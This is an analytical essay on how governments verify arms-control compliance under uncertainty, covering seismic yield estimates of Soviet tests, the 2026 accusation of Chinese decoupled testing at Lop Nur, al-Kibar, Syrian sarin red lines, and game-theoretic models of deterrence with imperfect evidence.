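From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Van der Vink and Paine blame the undersized correction, and *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) reached the same conclusion while the accusations were still being made. The accusers also noted that the largest explosions in Kazakhstan had grown markedly about two years after the treaty was signed. If the earlier ones had been at the limit, they argued, the later ones must have exceeded it. But the Soviet Union may have started below the limit, or moved its largest tests to Kazakhstan from Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic.

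An imprecise instrument makes it harder to show whether a test was lawful or unlawful, but its imprecision is not evidence of either. Some officials nevertheless treated the uncertainty as evidence of violations. In June 1988 the director of the arms control agency told Congress that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and gave this as the reason for calling violations likely.

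As a partial remedy, the treaty required each side to give the other the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct area, so that scientists could calibrate their formulas. This exchange depended on ratification, and the Senate withheld its consent partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough. Their doubts helped delay data that might have eased them, although many experts questioned the value of Soviet figures that nobody could check independently.

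### What one alarm is worth

Random error would cause false alarms even if the bias were gone. As an illustration, assume that readings follow a log-normal distribution around the true yield, with a factor-of-two uncertainty at 95 per cent confidence, and that the enforcer sounds an alarm at any reading of 300 kilotons or more. The natural logarithm of the reading then has a standard deviation of ln 2 / 1.96, or about 0.354. The chance that a test of true yield Y trips the alarm is

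1 − Φ(ln(300/Y) / 0.354),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| True yield | Chance of an alarm | Chance of no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 150 kilotons (lawful) | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| 200 kilotons | 13% | 87% |
| 300 kilotons | 50% | 50% |

Lawful tests rarely trigger this alarm, but it misses most tests at 200 kilotons and half of those at twice the limit. The chance of at least one false alarm also grows with the number of tests. For ten lawful tests at exactly 150 kilotons, it is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22 per cent.

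It is tempting to conclude that an alarm is 97.5 per cent likely to indicate a violation. But the 2.5 per cent is the chance of an alarm when the test is lawful, and the enforcer needs to know the chance that the test was unlawful given that the alarm has sounded. Bayes' rule gives that figure:

P(violation | alarm) = P(alarm | violation) × P(violation) / P(alarm).

Suppose one test in ten has a true yield of 200 kilotons and the rest are at the limit. Out of 1,000 tests, the 100 violations would set off about 13 alarms and the 900 lawful tests about 22. About 36 per cent of alarms would therefore come from violations, and the rest would be false.

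The probability that an alarm indicates a real violation depends heavily on how common violations were thought to be beforehand. If only one test in 100 is a violation, the same alarm leaves a probability of about 5 per cent; if half are, it leaves about 83 per cent. Analysts who suspected the Soviet Union and analysts who trusted it could therefore disagree about the same reading without either making an arithmetic error. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, compares the problem to finding marks on a frozen river and judging whether someone crossed, which depends partly on how thick the ice was and whether there was anything worth having on the other side.

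The study also criticised the Defense Department's account of the factor of two. The chance that a 300-kiloton test would be estimated at 150 kilotons or less was about 1 in 40. But in 1987 the department told senators that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons "may have, with 95 percent probability", a yield as high as 300, which made a test at twice the limit sound almost certain to pass as lawful.

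### What further readings add

More evidence helps to the extent that its errors are independent of those in the existing evidence. If a second method with independent errors also measures the explosion in the example at above 300 kilotons, the probability of a violation rises from 36 to about 74 per cent. If the second method makes the same errors as the first, the probability stays at 36 per cent.

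Repeated tests help in the same way. An enforcer trying to tell 150-kiloton tests from 200-kiloton ones might set the cutoff at about 173 kilotons, midway between them on a logarithmic scale. With a single reading, it would misclassify tests of either size about 34 per cent of the time. Averaging the logarithms of readings from ten tests of equal size would reduce that error rate to about 10 per cent.

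A country cannot rely on random error to hide cheating. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that the chance of two 300-kiloton tests both being measured at 150 kilotons or less was about 1 in 1,600. For all three of three such tests, it was about 1 in 64,000. The country also cannot choose the direction of the error, so a 300-kiloton test is as likely to be measured at 600 kilotons or more as at 150 or less.

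Combining methods can make yield estimates more precise. In data from Nevada, P waves alone gave yields with an uncertainty factor of 1.45, Lg waves (which are guided through the Earth's crust) gave 1.74, and a measure based on surface waves gave 2.13. A weighted average of the three brought the factor down to 1.33. Because the methods' random errors were statistically independent, even the least precise method improved the estimate.

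Averaging more tests does not remove a bias that they all share. Suppose that every reading in the example is 50 per cent too high. Ten lawful tests at the limit would then average about 225 kilotons, and further tests would make the enforcer more confident of the wrong figure. The chance that a lawful test sets off an alarm would rise from 2.5 to about 21 per cent, and the chance of at least one false alarm in ten lawful tests would be about 90 per cent. An enforcer who did not know about the bias would still take an alarm to mean a 36 per cent chance of a violation, when the true figure had fallen to about 21 per cent.

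To remove their bias, American seismologists needed either waves that the hot rock under Nevada did not weaken or a Soviet explosion whose yield they knew. Recording more P waves from Kazakhstan, or asking another agency to apply the same formula, would not have removed it.

### The 1988 review and the joint experiment

The Office of Technology Assessment looked at the whole series of Soviet tests instead of the few highest estimates. Of more than 200 tests since 1974, about 10 had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many appeared to break the limit. About half of all tests held exactly at the limit should have central estimates above it, so a few high estimates would be expected from two countries that tested up to the limit. The office concluded that the Soviet record was consistent with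 compliance.

It also published estimates by the seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues for the six largest explosions in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. These averaged about 153 kilotons from P waves alone and 150 when Sykes's group added surface waves where it could. The highest estimate fell from 176 to 161. However, the group had chosen its bias correction to make the P-wave and surface-wave estimates agree, so their agreement was not an independent check on the correction.

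The study recommended calibrating the Soviet site and predicted that this would reduce the uncertainty of seismic estimates to a factor of 1.3. The Reagan administration wanted to measure each large test on site with a system called CORRTEX, which it claimed had the same uncertainty. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the spreading shock wave crushes the cable. How fast the cable shortens indicates the yield. For a test near the limit, a one-metre error in the distance from the explosion changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. CORRTEX also cannot be used on secret tests, because the host has to let foreign technicians set up their equipment beforehand.

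In 1988 the two countries tested the methods together in the Joint Verification Experiment, with one nuclear test at each side's site. At the Nevada test, CORRTEX measured about 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently over the treaty limit, but American officials said the explosion had complied. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations, which the Americans had dismissed as unreliable, had measured 140 kilotons. The American officials were probably right, but they were asking for an allowance for measurement error that the charges against the Soviet Union had often left out.

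The Soviet test took place on 14 September 1988. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification Experiment of 1988*, Sykes and Ekstrom combined body waves and surface waves to estimate its yield at 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site measurements. They gave an uncertainty factor of 1.28 at 68 per cent confidence, or about 1.6 at 95 per cent.

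One well-measured explosion does little to reduce random error, but it can test a correction that affected every earlier estimate. Sykes and Ekstrom concluded that the result supported earlier findings that the Soviet Union had complied. The check was incomplete because a calibration may hold only for the part of a test site with the same geology. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. Lg waves recorded in Norway were available for four of the more recent tests, and the yields estimated from them were all within a factor of 1.3 of the published figures.

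In February 1990 the Bush administration's annual compliance report dropped the word "likely" and said "past evidence suggested" that some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. The Senate unanimously approved the treaty that September, after the two governments agreed on new verification procedures.

Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials exaggerated the uncertainty to delay a complete test ban. They quote a former Pentagon official who wrote in 1988 that some in the government saw CORRTEX's limitations as virtues because they could help delay a ban. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment study, and Paine worked for an environmental group involved in the test-ban debate, so their account of officials' motives deserves more caution than the seismic results.

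### When the limit is zero

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 replaces the yield threshold with a ban on all nuclear explosions. Liang (2026) writes in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that the negotiators understood this to include any explosion that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. Specialists call this the zero-yield standard. It avoids arguments about whether a test was 149 kilotons or 151. But the smallest violations release hardly any energy, so the evidence is weakest for tests just over the line.

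To find a violation, an enforcer no longer has to measure the yield, but it does have to detect a faint event, establish that it was an explosion and not an earthquake, and then establish that the explosion was nuclear. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that this becomes harder as explosions get smaller, because small earthquakes and industrial blasts are far more common than large ones.

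A country can make its tests even fainter by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. A 2012 National Academies of Sciences report, which Liang cites, put the largest recorded reduction at a factor of 70, in a salt dome. It estimated a factor of 20 to 40 for hard rock, so a 400-ton explosion would look like one of about 10 to 20 tons. But the tester cannot be sure how well the muffling will work and may produce a larger signal than intended.

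These difficulties are central to a dispute that began on 6 February 2026. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests and had used decoupling to hide them. He said that one test took place on 22 June 2020 and that China had been preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. The United States had raised concerns in 2019 about activity at Lop Nur, China's former test site, but had not previously accused China directly of violating its obligations.

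On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, added that the event occurred at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time with a magnitude of about 2.75. NDTV's *12 Seconds Apart* quotes him as seeing "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion".

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, which runs a worldwide monitoring network, was more cautious. Its head, Robert Floyd, said the same day that the network had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) identifies the station that recorded them as PS23 in Kazakhstan. Floyd said the network could detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tons or more, that both events were far below that level, and that these data alone could not establish their cause with confidence.

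NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, published its own analysis on 19 February. It found a small signal from the Lop Nur region at the time Yeaw had given, but could not fix the location precisely. The compression waves were strong compared with the shear waves, which is consistent with an explosion. But NORSAR noted that earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when the evidence comes mainly from one good station. It said it could neither confirm nor refute the American charge.

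China's foreign ministry had already called the accusation "completely groundless" on 11 February and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno referred to that announcement just before he made the accusation. According to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), an analysis from a Polish research institute, no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the accusation by 17 February.

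NORSAR's finding makes an explosion somewhat more likely, but how much more depends on how often small earthquakes near Lop Nur would look the same at that station. Yeaw is therefore much more confident than the published seismic evidence can support, although the United States may have unreleased intelligence. The claim of decoupling also makes the charge harder to disprove, because a muffled test and a small natural tremor would both leave a faint signal. Proof of an explosion would still not show whether it was nuclear or chemical.

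Floyd said that the treaty provides ways to investigate smaller explosions, but that nobody can use them until it enters into force. China and the United States have both signed the treaty without ratifying it. The evidence that might settle the dispute depends on ratification, as the exchange of yields did under the 1974 treaty.

The United States has since tried to get better at recognising such signals. On 30 September 2026 it set off chemical explosives underground in an experiment that, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026), was meant to help detect low-yield nuclear explosions. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to the allegations against China. Analysts who apply the experiment's results to Lop Nur will have to allow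 for any difference in the rock, as earlier analysts had to when they applied the Nevada formula to Kazakhstan.

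## How much proof is enough, and what can be done with less

Disputes like the one over Lop Nur can go unresolved for years, and governments have to make decisions in the meantime. During the Cold War, American officials developed a standard for how good their evidence of Soviet compliance had to be before they would accept a treaty. They conceded that small violations might go unnoticed. Critics objected to that tolerance and asked what the United States would do about the violations it did notice.

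### Adequate and effective verification

When Defense Secretary Harold Brown defended SALT II before the Senate in 1979, he called verification "adequate" if the United States could identify any evasion large enough to pose a significant risk, and do so in time to respond. The Reagan administration wanted a stricter standard and replaced the word with "effective", a change discussed in Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*. But when Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, explained the new term during the Senate debate on the INF Treaty in 1988, his test was much the same. The United States had to be able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the violator any benefit. CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* contains a similar test and adds that the ability to detect and respond helps deter violations. The methods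 of verification changed more than the standard did. SALT II relied on satellites and listening posts, while the INF Treaty also let inspectors visit missile sites at short notice.

Nitze's test depends on timing as well as detection. If a violator needs 24 months to turn its first hidden missile into a militarily significant force, and the enforcer needs 15 months to deploy a counterweight, the enforcer has nine months to detect the violation. A monitoring system that usually takes a year would fail, even if it eventually detected every violation.

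The test tolerates small violations because they are harder to find and less dangerous. Suppose inspectors have a 2 per cent chance of finding any one hidden missile in a year, independently of the others. The probability that they find at least one of *n* missiles is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 10 per cent for 5 missiles, 64 per cent for 50 and 98 per cent for 200.

Nitze made a similar argument about the INF Treaty. According to *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, a news report from the time, he told senators that no system could guarantee that the Soviets had not hidden some missiles. But he said they could maintain a militarily significant secret force only at great cost and risk, and without flight tests they would trust it less each year. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, also testified that the Soviets could hide "a single weapon, or several weapons", but not an effective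 military force (Los Angeles Times, 1988).

This reasoning suited two countries that each had thousands of nuclear warheads, because a handful of extra missiles would hardly have changed the balance between them. It doesn't work for a red line against a state's first bomb, where even the smallest violation is significant. The enforcer then needs much better evidence but usually has fewer rights to inspect.

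Critics of the standard argued that violations too small to matter individually could add up, and the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) warned that they could alter the military balance. From 1983, critics could also point to a radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, which American intelligence found that year. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 let each side build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outward, where they would be of little use for guiding missile defences. The Soviet government said the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking objects in space, and did not admit the violation until 1989.

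Americans disagreed about whether the radar was significant. In *The Verification Issue*, the Heritage Foundation listed it among the most serious Soviet violations, along with the SS-25 missile, which Moscow called a permitted modernisation of an older type. Others thought one unfinished radar added little to Soviet defences. Senator Malcolm Wallop, a critic of arms control, complained that such arguments were legalistic and distracted from the state of America's own forces.

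Allan Krass, who studied verification for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), replied in effect that no stricter standard was workable. Secretary of State James Baker tried to answer part of the objection when he presented the START treaty to the Senate in 1992. He said that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate danger. This addition makes slow cheating harder to overlook, but it does not make punishing it any easier.

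### What follows detection

Fred Iklé, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection deters a violator only if it also expects the consequences to outweigh the gains. He developed the argument in "After Detection—What?", a *Foreign Affairs* article of January 1961. A violator that thinks it can discourage, circumvent or absorb the response has little reason to fear inspectors.

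The chance of a penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that the enforcer responds. If inspectors detect 90 per cent of violations but the enforcer responds to only one in ten of those, 9 per cent of violations are penalised. If inspectors detect only 50 per cent but the enforcer responds to half of those, 25 per cent are penalised. In this example, a firmer reputation for responding would help the enforcer more than better instruments would.

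Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, sets out Iklé's distinction between two military responses to a violation. Restorative measures return the injured side to where it would have been without the agreement, for instance by resuming its own nuclear tests. These deter poorly, because a violator gains if it escapes notice and loses nothing if caught. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punitive measures, such as a military build-up, leave the violator worse off than if it had complied, but they also burden the country that carries them out. Iklé thought a government had to show it would accept higher defence spending and a more dangerous arms competition.

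Iklé gave several reasons why a government might not respond to a violation. Its other policies towards the violator may seem more important than punishing something already done. Public anger fades quickly, which he thought was part of the reason world opinion is weak. He also expected some citizens to oppose any military response for fear of nuclear war. A violator can encourage this reluctance and use the weaknesses of international organisations to delay a decision.

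Roberts adds that a violation rarely threatens every party to a treaty equally. Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian governments took little interest in Iraq's. Writing in 2001, he found few cases where anyone had restored compliance without a change of regime. Libya became an exception two years later, when it agreed to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes while Muammar Gaddafi was still in power.

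### Who judges, and who has to prove the case

A treaty usually gives an accused state somewhere to answer the charge. Many governments lack satellites and large intelligence services, so they rely on international organisations to judge compliance, as the Arms Control Association points out. The United Nations Security Council makes the final decision on enforcing the main treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution against itself or an ally. When one state announces a red line alone, that state makes the accusation, judges the evidence and carries out the penalty.

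Nuclear safeguards can put the burden of proof on the accused, unlike a criminal trial, where the accuser has to prove the case and the suspect can stay silent. The IAEA's board can report a state to the Security Council if inspectors cannot verify that it has not diverted nuclear material, even without proof that it did. The Security Council placed a similar burden on Iraq after 1991. This stops a guilty state from escaping penalties by obstructing inspectors, but it can also penalise an innocent one that has other reasons for secrecy or has lost its records. The burden is easier to defend when the state has agreed to inspections, because a state that never accepted the red line can reasonably ask why it should have to prove its innocence.

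Even an enforcer with good evidence may be unwilling to publish it. Photographs and intercepted messages can reveal how the enforcer obtained them to the target, which can then close off the source. SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, a chapter from Krass's study, describes an early example. From 1961, American officials refused even to admit that they photographed the Soviet Union from space. President Carter publicly admitted it in 1978, but resistance from the intelligence agencies helped prevent him from releasing pictures to support SALT II, so the public had to decide whether the treaty was verifiable without seeing some of the best evidence.

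Iklé thought that evidence of a violation had to strike the public as authoritative and impartial. Governments that ask others to trust secret evidence depend on their record for credibility, and the American record was damaged well before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan, a charge known as "Yellow Rain". According to Roberts, the administration's failure to persuade others led many friendly governments to doubt American evidence in general. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan and could not convince critics that the plant had made weapons. Roberts also notes that disputing the evidence can be a convenient way to avoid the burden of responding.

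### The reactor at al-Kibar

The American decision about a Syrian reactor in 2007 shows how the proof a government needs depends on exactly where it places its line. Officials described the evidence to reporters the following April, in the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). Starting in 2001, American agencies had information about contacts between North Korean nuclear specialists and senior Syrians. By 2003 they judged that the two countries were probably cooperating on nuclear work, but they did not know where. In 2005 they received indications of a project in eastern Syria, then searched satellite images and found a large building near the Euphrates, at a place they called al-Kibar.

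Satellite images revealed little about the building. Syria had disguised its shape with thin outer walls and a false roof, and analysts could see no cooling system or heavy ventilation. In spring 2007 the United States obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, including some from inside. Analysts matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls to the satellite images. The photographs showed a gas-cooled reactor like the one North Korea used to make plutonium at Yongbyon. The building had no power lines, so the reactor was probably not meant to generate electricity.

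The agencies told President Bush they had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea were cooperating on nuclear work. They had medium confidence that North Korea was helping to build this particular reactor. They had low confidence that the plutonium was for a weapons programme, because they had not found the other parts of one. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* noted that the missing parts included a plant to separate plutonium from spent fuel and any identifiable means of making fuel for the reactor.

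The officials told the reporters that they believed there was a weapons programme, because they could see no other use for the reactor. "Low confidence" described how little direct evidence supported that belief, but a listener could easily have taken it to mean that a programme was unlikely.

Bush recalls in his memoir, *Decision Points*, that he told Israeli prime minister Ehud Olmert he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies would say it had a weapons programme. His administration considered combining diplomacy with a threat of force to get the reactor dismantled or disabled. Israel saw the reactor as a threat to its existence and destroyed it on 6 September 2007. A senior American official said that Israel had neither asked for nor received a "green light".

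If the red line had been building a secret plutonium reactor, the agencies would have had high confidence that Syria had crossed it. But Bush was asking about a weapons programme, which could be plausibly inferred but for which he had no direct evidence. Israel was also under more time pressure. American officials thought Syria could start the reactor at any moment, though it was more likely to spend weeks or months testing it first, and bombing a running reactor could have spread radioactive material.

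Syria demolished what was left of the building on 10 October and later buried the site. The White House (2008) said this cover-up reinforced its confidence that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes. The cover-up is better evidence of a secret reactor than of a bomb, since Syria had reason to hide an undeclared reactor whatever its purpose.

The United States kept its evidence secret for seven months after the strike, and The Washington Times (2008) reported that members of Congress complained about the secrecy. Officials said they had feared that publicity would push Syria to retaliate. The delay may have helped avoid a war, but it also gave Syria time to clear the site before international inspectors arrived in June 2008. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor. This supported the agencies' strongest conclusion but did not resolve the weaker one about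 weapons.

### Sarin attacks in Syria

President Obama's red line of August 2012 was only partly a capability red line, because it was mainly about using chemical weapons. Syria had already acknowledged having such weapons, and Obama did not threaten to attack it for possessing them. His original remark referred to "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons being moved or used, which left room to argue that a small attack did not count. The Arms Control Association (2013) describes the line as covering the "use or movement" of chemical weapons within Syria, but by April 2013 the administration was describing it as use, or transfer to terrorist groups.

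The intelligence agencies' first reports were of small attacks. On 25 April 2013 the White House told Congress that the agencies assessed, "with varying degrees of confidence", that the Syrian government had used the nerve agent sarin. Part of the evidence came from what the White House called physiological samples, apparently hair and blood. But the chain of custody, the record of who had held the samples, was unclear. Brookings' *Source*, a commentary on the evidence, reported that blood samples had taken two weeks to reach Western hands.

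The samples could show that someone had been exposed to sarin, but not how or by whom. In its letter, the administration said that it needed corroborated facts and alluded to the country's recent experience with intelligence assessments, evidently in Iraq. It called for a fuller United Nations investigation and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House suspects Syria used chemical weapons, seeks inquiry* (2013), avoided declaring that Syria had crossed the line. This caution reduced the risk of a false alarm, but it also meant that a government could probably use small amounts of sarin for some time without punishment.

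On 13 June, the administration said it now had high confidence that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons several times in the previous year (Rhodes, 2013, *Text of White House Statement on Chemical Weapons in Syria*). It estimated that these attacks had killed 100 to 150 people. It promised the Syrian opposition more help, including military support, but did not strike.

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit suburbs of Damascus and killed hundreds of people, more than 1,400 by the American estimate. The attack was so large that it left plenty of evidence, including victims, videos and rocket parts, and United Nations inspectors were already in the city. They confirmed the use of sarin, though their mandate did not allow them to say who had fired it. The United States blamed the Syrian government with high confidence.

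Better evidence still did not lead to a strike. The British parliament voted against taking part, and Obama asked Congress for authorisation, which he seemed unlikely to get. In September the United States and Russia agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. By mid-2014 it had handed over about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals.

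Syria thus gave up chemical weapons that the red line had never prohibited it from possessing, after the threat had failed to prevent their use. But inspectors could remove only the weapons they knew about. They later found gaps in Syria's declaration, and in April 2017 another sarin attack killed dozens of people at Khan Shaykhun. Critics argue that not striking Syria in 2013 damaged American credibility more widely, but research on reputation only partly supports this claim.

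### Responses that need less proof

Bush and Obama both looked for a response between an air strike and doing nothing. A National Institute for Public Policy study (2018) of how to respond to arms control violations covers options including inaction, diplomatic pressure, economic sanctions and military action. Milder responses require less proof because they do less damage if the suspicion is wrong.

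Let *p* be the probability that the target crossed the line, *B* the net benefit of a response if it did, and *C* the net harm if it did not. Responding is better than doing nothing when

pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (B + C).

Suppose that for an air strike *B* is 60 and *C* is 40, and that for sanctions *B* is 20 and *C* is 5. The strike beats inaction when *p* is above 40 per cent, and sanctions beat it when *p* is above 20 per cent. However, the strike beats sanctions only when *p* is above about 47 per cent. An enforcer with a milder option should therefore demand more proof before using force, as long as it has time to try that option.

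The proof needed also depends on the stakes. If *B* for the strike were 160, as it might be for a country that feared for its survival, the strike would be better than inaction at any probability above 20 per cent. Different stakes may help explain why Israel and the United States acted differently on similar evidence about al-Kibar.

**Consultation commissions.** The easiest response is to ask the other side privately for an explanation. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a Standing Consultative Commission, which usually met at least twice a year. When the Americans objected in the 1970s that a Soviet air defence radar seemed to be being used in missile defence tests, the activity stopped. When the Soviets complained about shelters that hid American missile silos during construction, the Americans made the shelters smaller.

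A mistaken question does little harm beyond causing some irritation and perhaps giving a clue about the questioner's sources. But if the suspicion is right, the violator gains time. Roberts quotes an American defence secretary who called the commission "a diplomatic carpet" for Soviet violations. The equivalent body under the INF Treaty also failed to settle the dispute over Russia's cruise missile. When it held a second meeting on the matter in December 2017, the United States was already considering military responses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018).

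**Special and challenge inspections.** The IAEA can ask for a special inspection at a site that a state has not declared, but it has very rarely done so. Romania's new government invited one in 1992 to clarify its predecessor's nuclear work. North Korea refused one in 1993 and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection of another on short notice, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

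If the suspicion is wrong, an inspection may expose lawful military or commercial secrets and embarrass the accuser. Even if inspectors find nothing, the suspicion may remain, because the target could have moved the evidence. Governments also hesitate to request inspections partly because a request amounts to a public accusation. The INF Treaty reduced this problem by giving each side an annual quota of short-notice visits to listed sites, which it could use without accusing anyone.

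Sanctions are reversible, and governments use them far more often than special inspections. The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions dataset lists more than 1,400 cases between 1945 and 2005, over many kinds of disputes. The American negotiator Robert Gallucci said sanctions played an important role in moving North Korea towards its 1994 nuclear agreement with the United States.

If the suspicion is wrong, lifting the sanctions does not compensate everyone who lost a job or went without medicine. Sanctions can also outlast the evidence for them, as they did in Iraq, because removing them may require a vote or look like a concession. Their terms can make them easier to restore or to lift. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran allowed United Nations sanctions to return without a new vote, and they returned in 2025. An enforcer acting on partial proof could set sanctions to expire unless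 it renews them, so that it must defend the evidence again to keep them.

**Covert disruption.** A government can also sabotage equipment, corrupt software or interfere with suppliers. In 1979 saboteurs, widely believed to be Israeli, blew up reactor parts in a French port before the manufacturer could ship them to Iraq. The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly built by the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges in Iran about thirty years later.

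Sabotage usually kills fewer people than an air strike and gives the target a way to avoid retaliating, since neither side has to admit what happened. But if the suspicion is wrong, the enforcer has damaged a lawful facility and may have endangered its workers. Stuxnet also spread to computers far from Iran. Because the enforcer does not have to publish its evidence, outsiders have little chance to catch a mistake beforehand. A target that blames an accident will not learn that it has crossed anyone's line, so secret sabotage may delay a programme without deterring the next attempt. Nobody outside the governments involved knows how often they have used sabotage, since successful operations may never become public.

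## When deterrence survives uncertain violations

Sanctions, sabotage and air strikes deter a target only if it expects to be better off complying. An enforcer that misses some violations and punishes some innocent states can still deter the target, as long as it doesn't make these errors too often. How often is too often depends on how much the target would gain by violating, how much the punishment would harm it, and whether the enforcer is willing to act on doubtful evidence.

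### The target's choice

Let G be the target's gain from crossing the red line, and suppose that it keeps this gain even if the enforcer punishes it. Let C be the cost of the punishment to the target, p the probability that the enforcer punishes a target that has violated, and q the probability that it punishes one that has complied. A target that violates can expect G − pC. A target that complies can expect −qC, because the enforcer may punish it by mistake. Complying is at least as good as violating when

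(p − q)C ≥ G.

Suppose C is 10, G is 3 and p is 0.6. If q is 0.2, the left side is 4 and the target complies. If q is 0.4, the left side is 2 and the target violates. The enforcer punishes the same share of violators in both cases, but in the second it punishes so many innocent targets that complying offers too little protection.

Violating raises the target's chance of punishment from q to p, and it is this increase, p − q, that deters. Lowering the chance of punishing a compliant target by ten percentage points therefore deters as much as raising the chance of punishing a violator by ten points. If p and q are equal, no punishment deters, however severe. This is why a threat also needs, as Schelling pointed out, a believable promise to spare those who comply.

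An enforcer can compensate for poor evidence with a heavier punishment. In the example, C has to be at least 2.5 times G when q is 0.2, and five times G when q is 0.4. The seismic alarm described earlier, which sounded at readings of 300 kilotons, went off for about 13 per cent of 200-kiloton tests and 2.5 per cent of lawful ones, so the punishment would have to be about ten times the tester's gain. Lowering the alarm to 173 kilotons would reduce the ratio to about three, but the enforcer would then punish about a third of lawful tests at the limit.

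More generally, lowering the bar for an alarm strengthens deterrence as long as it raises the chance of catching a violator by more than it raises the chance of a false alarm. In the earlier suspicion score example, moving the bar from 6 to 4 widened the gap between these two chances only from 60 to 63 percentage points but more than doubled the false alarms. A bar chosen only for its deterrent effect can therefore subject innocent states to many false alarms.

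The condition also assumes that punishment harms an innocent target as much as a guilty one. If an innocent target can clear its name and have the sanctions lifted early, its loss might be 5 instead of 10. With p at 0.6 and q at 0.4, a violator would then expect to lose 6 to punishment and a complier only 2. The difference of 4 exceeds the gain of 3, so deterrence works again even though the evidence has not improved.

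### Whether the enforcer will act

So far p and q have been fixed, but they depend on how the enforcer decides to respond to an alarm. Game theorists study this decision with inspection games. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines these as models in which an inspector checks whether someone is meeting a legal obligation they may have an interest in violating.

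The early work dates from the 1960s, when talks on a nuclear test ban had stalled over the number of inspections. The United States wanted seven a year and the Soviet Union offered three, according to *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991). Several game theorists worked on how to use such a quota, since an inspector who uses a visit on one suspicious tremor has fewer left to deter a later violation. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) presents the general problem as an extension of a statistical hypothesis test. The inspected party chooses whether to violate and can take the quality of the test into account, whereas in an ordinary test the truth is fixed before anyone collects data.

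Suppose now that an alarm sounds with probability 0.6 for a violator and 0.2 for a complier. The enforcer acts only after an alarm, and it gains 2 if it punishes a violator and loses 1 if it punishes a complier.

If the target never violated, every alarm would be false. The enforcer would have no reason to punish, so the target could violate safely. If the target always violated, the enforcer would act on every alarm, and the target would do better by complying. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the target violates some of the time and the enforcer acts on some alarms.

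Let v be the probability that the target violates. The enforcer is indifferent between acting on an alarm and ignoring it when

2 × 0.6v = 1 × 0.2(1 − v),

which gives v = 1/7, or about 14 per cent. Let r be the share of alarms that the enforcer acts on. The target is indifferent between violating and complying when

r × (0.6 − 0.2) × 10 = 3,

so the enforcer acts on 75 per cent of alarms.

In 700 such cases there would be 100 violations, which set off 60 alarms, and 600 cases of compliance, which set off 120. The enforcer would act on 135 of these 180 alarms and punish 45 violators and 90 innocent targets, so two-thirds of its punishments would be mistakes. It would still break even, because it gains twice as much from punishing a violator as it loses from punishing an innocent target. Deterrence survives in a limited sense, since the violation rate is 14 per cent, compared with 100 per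 cent if the enforcer never acted.

If neither government can see the other's motives, each government's choice will look roughly random to the other, even if neither is choosing at random. Some targets want the weapon more than others, and some enforcers are more willing to act.

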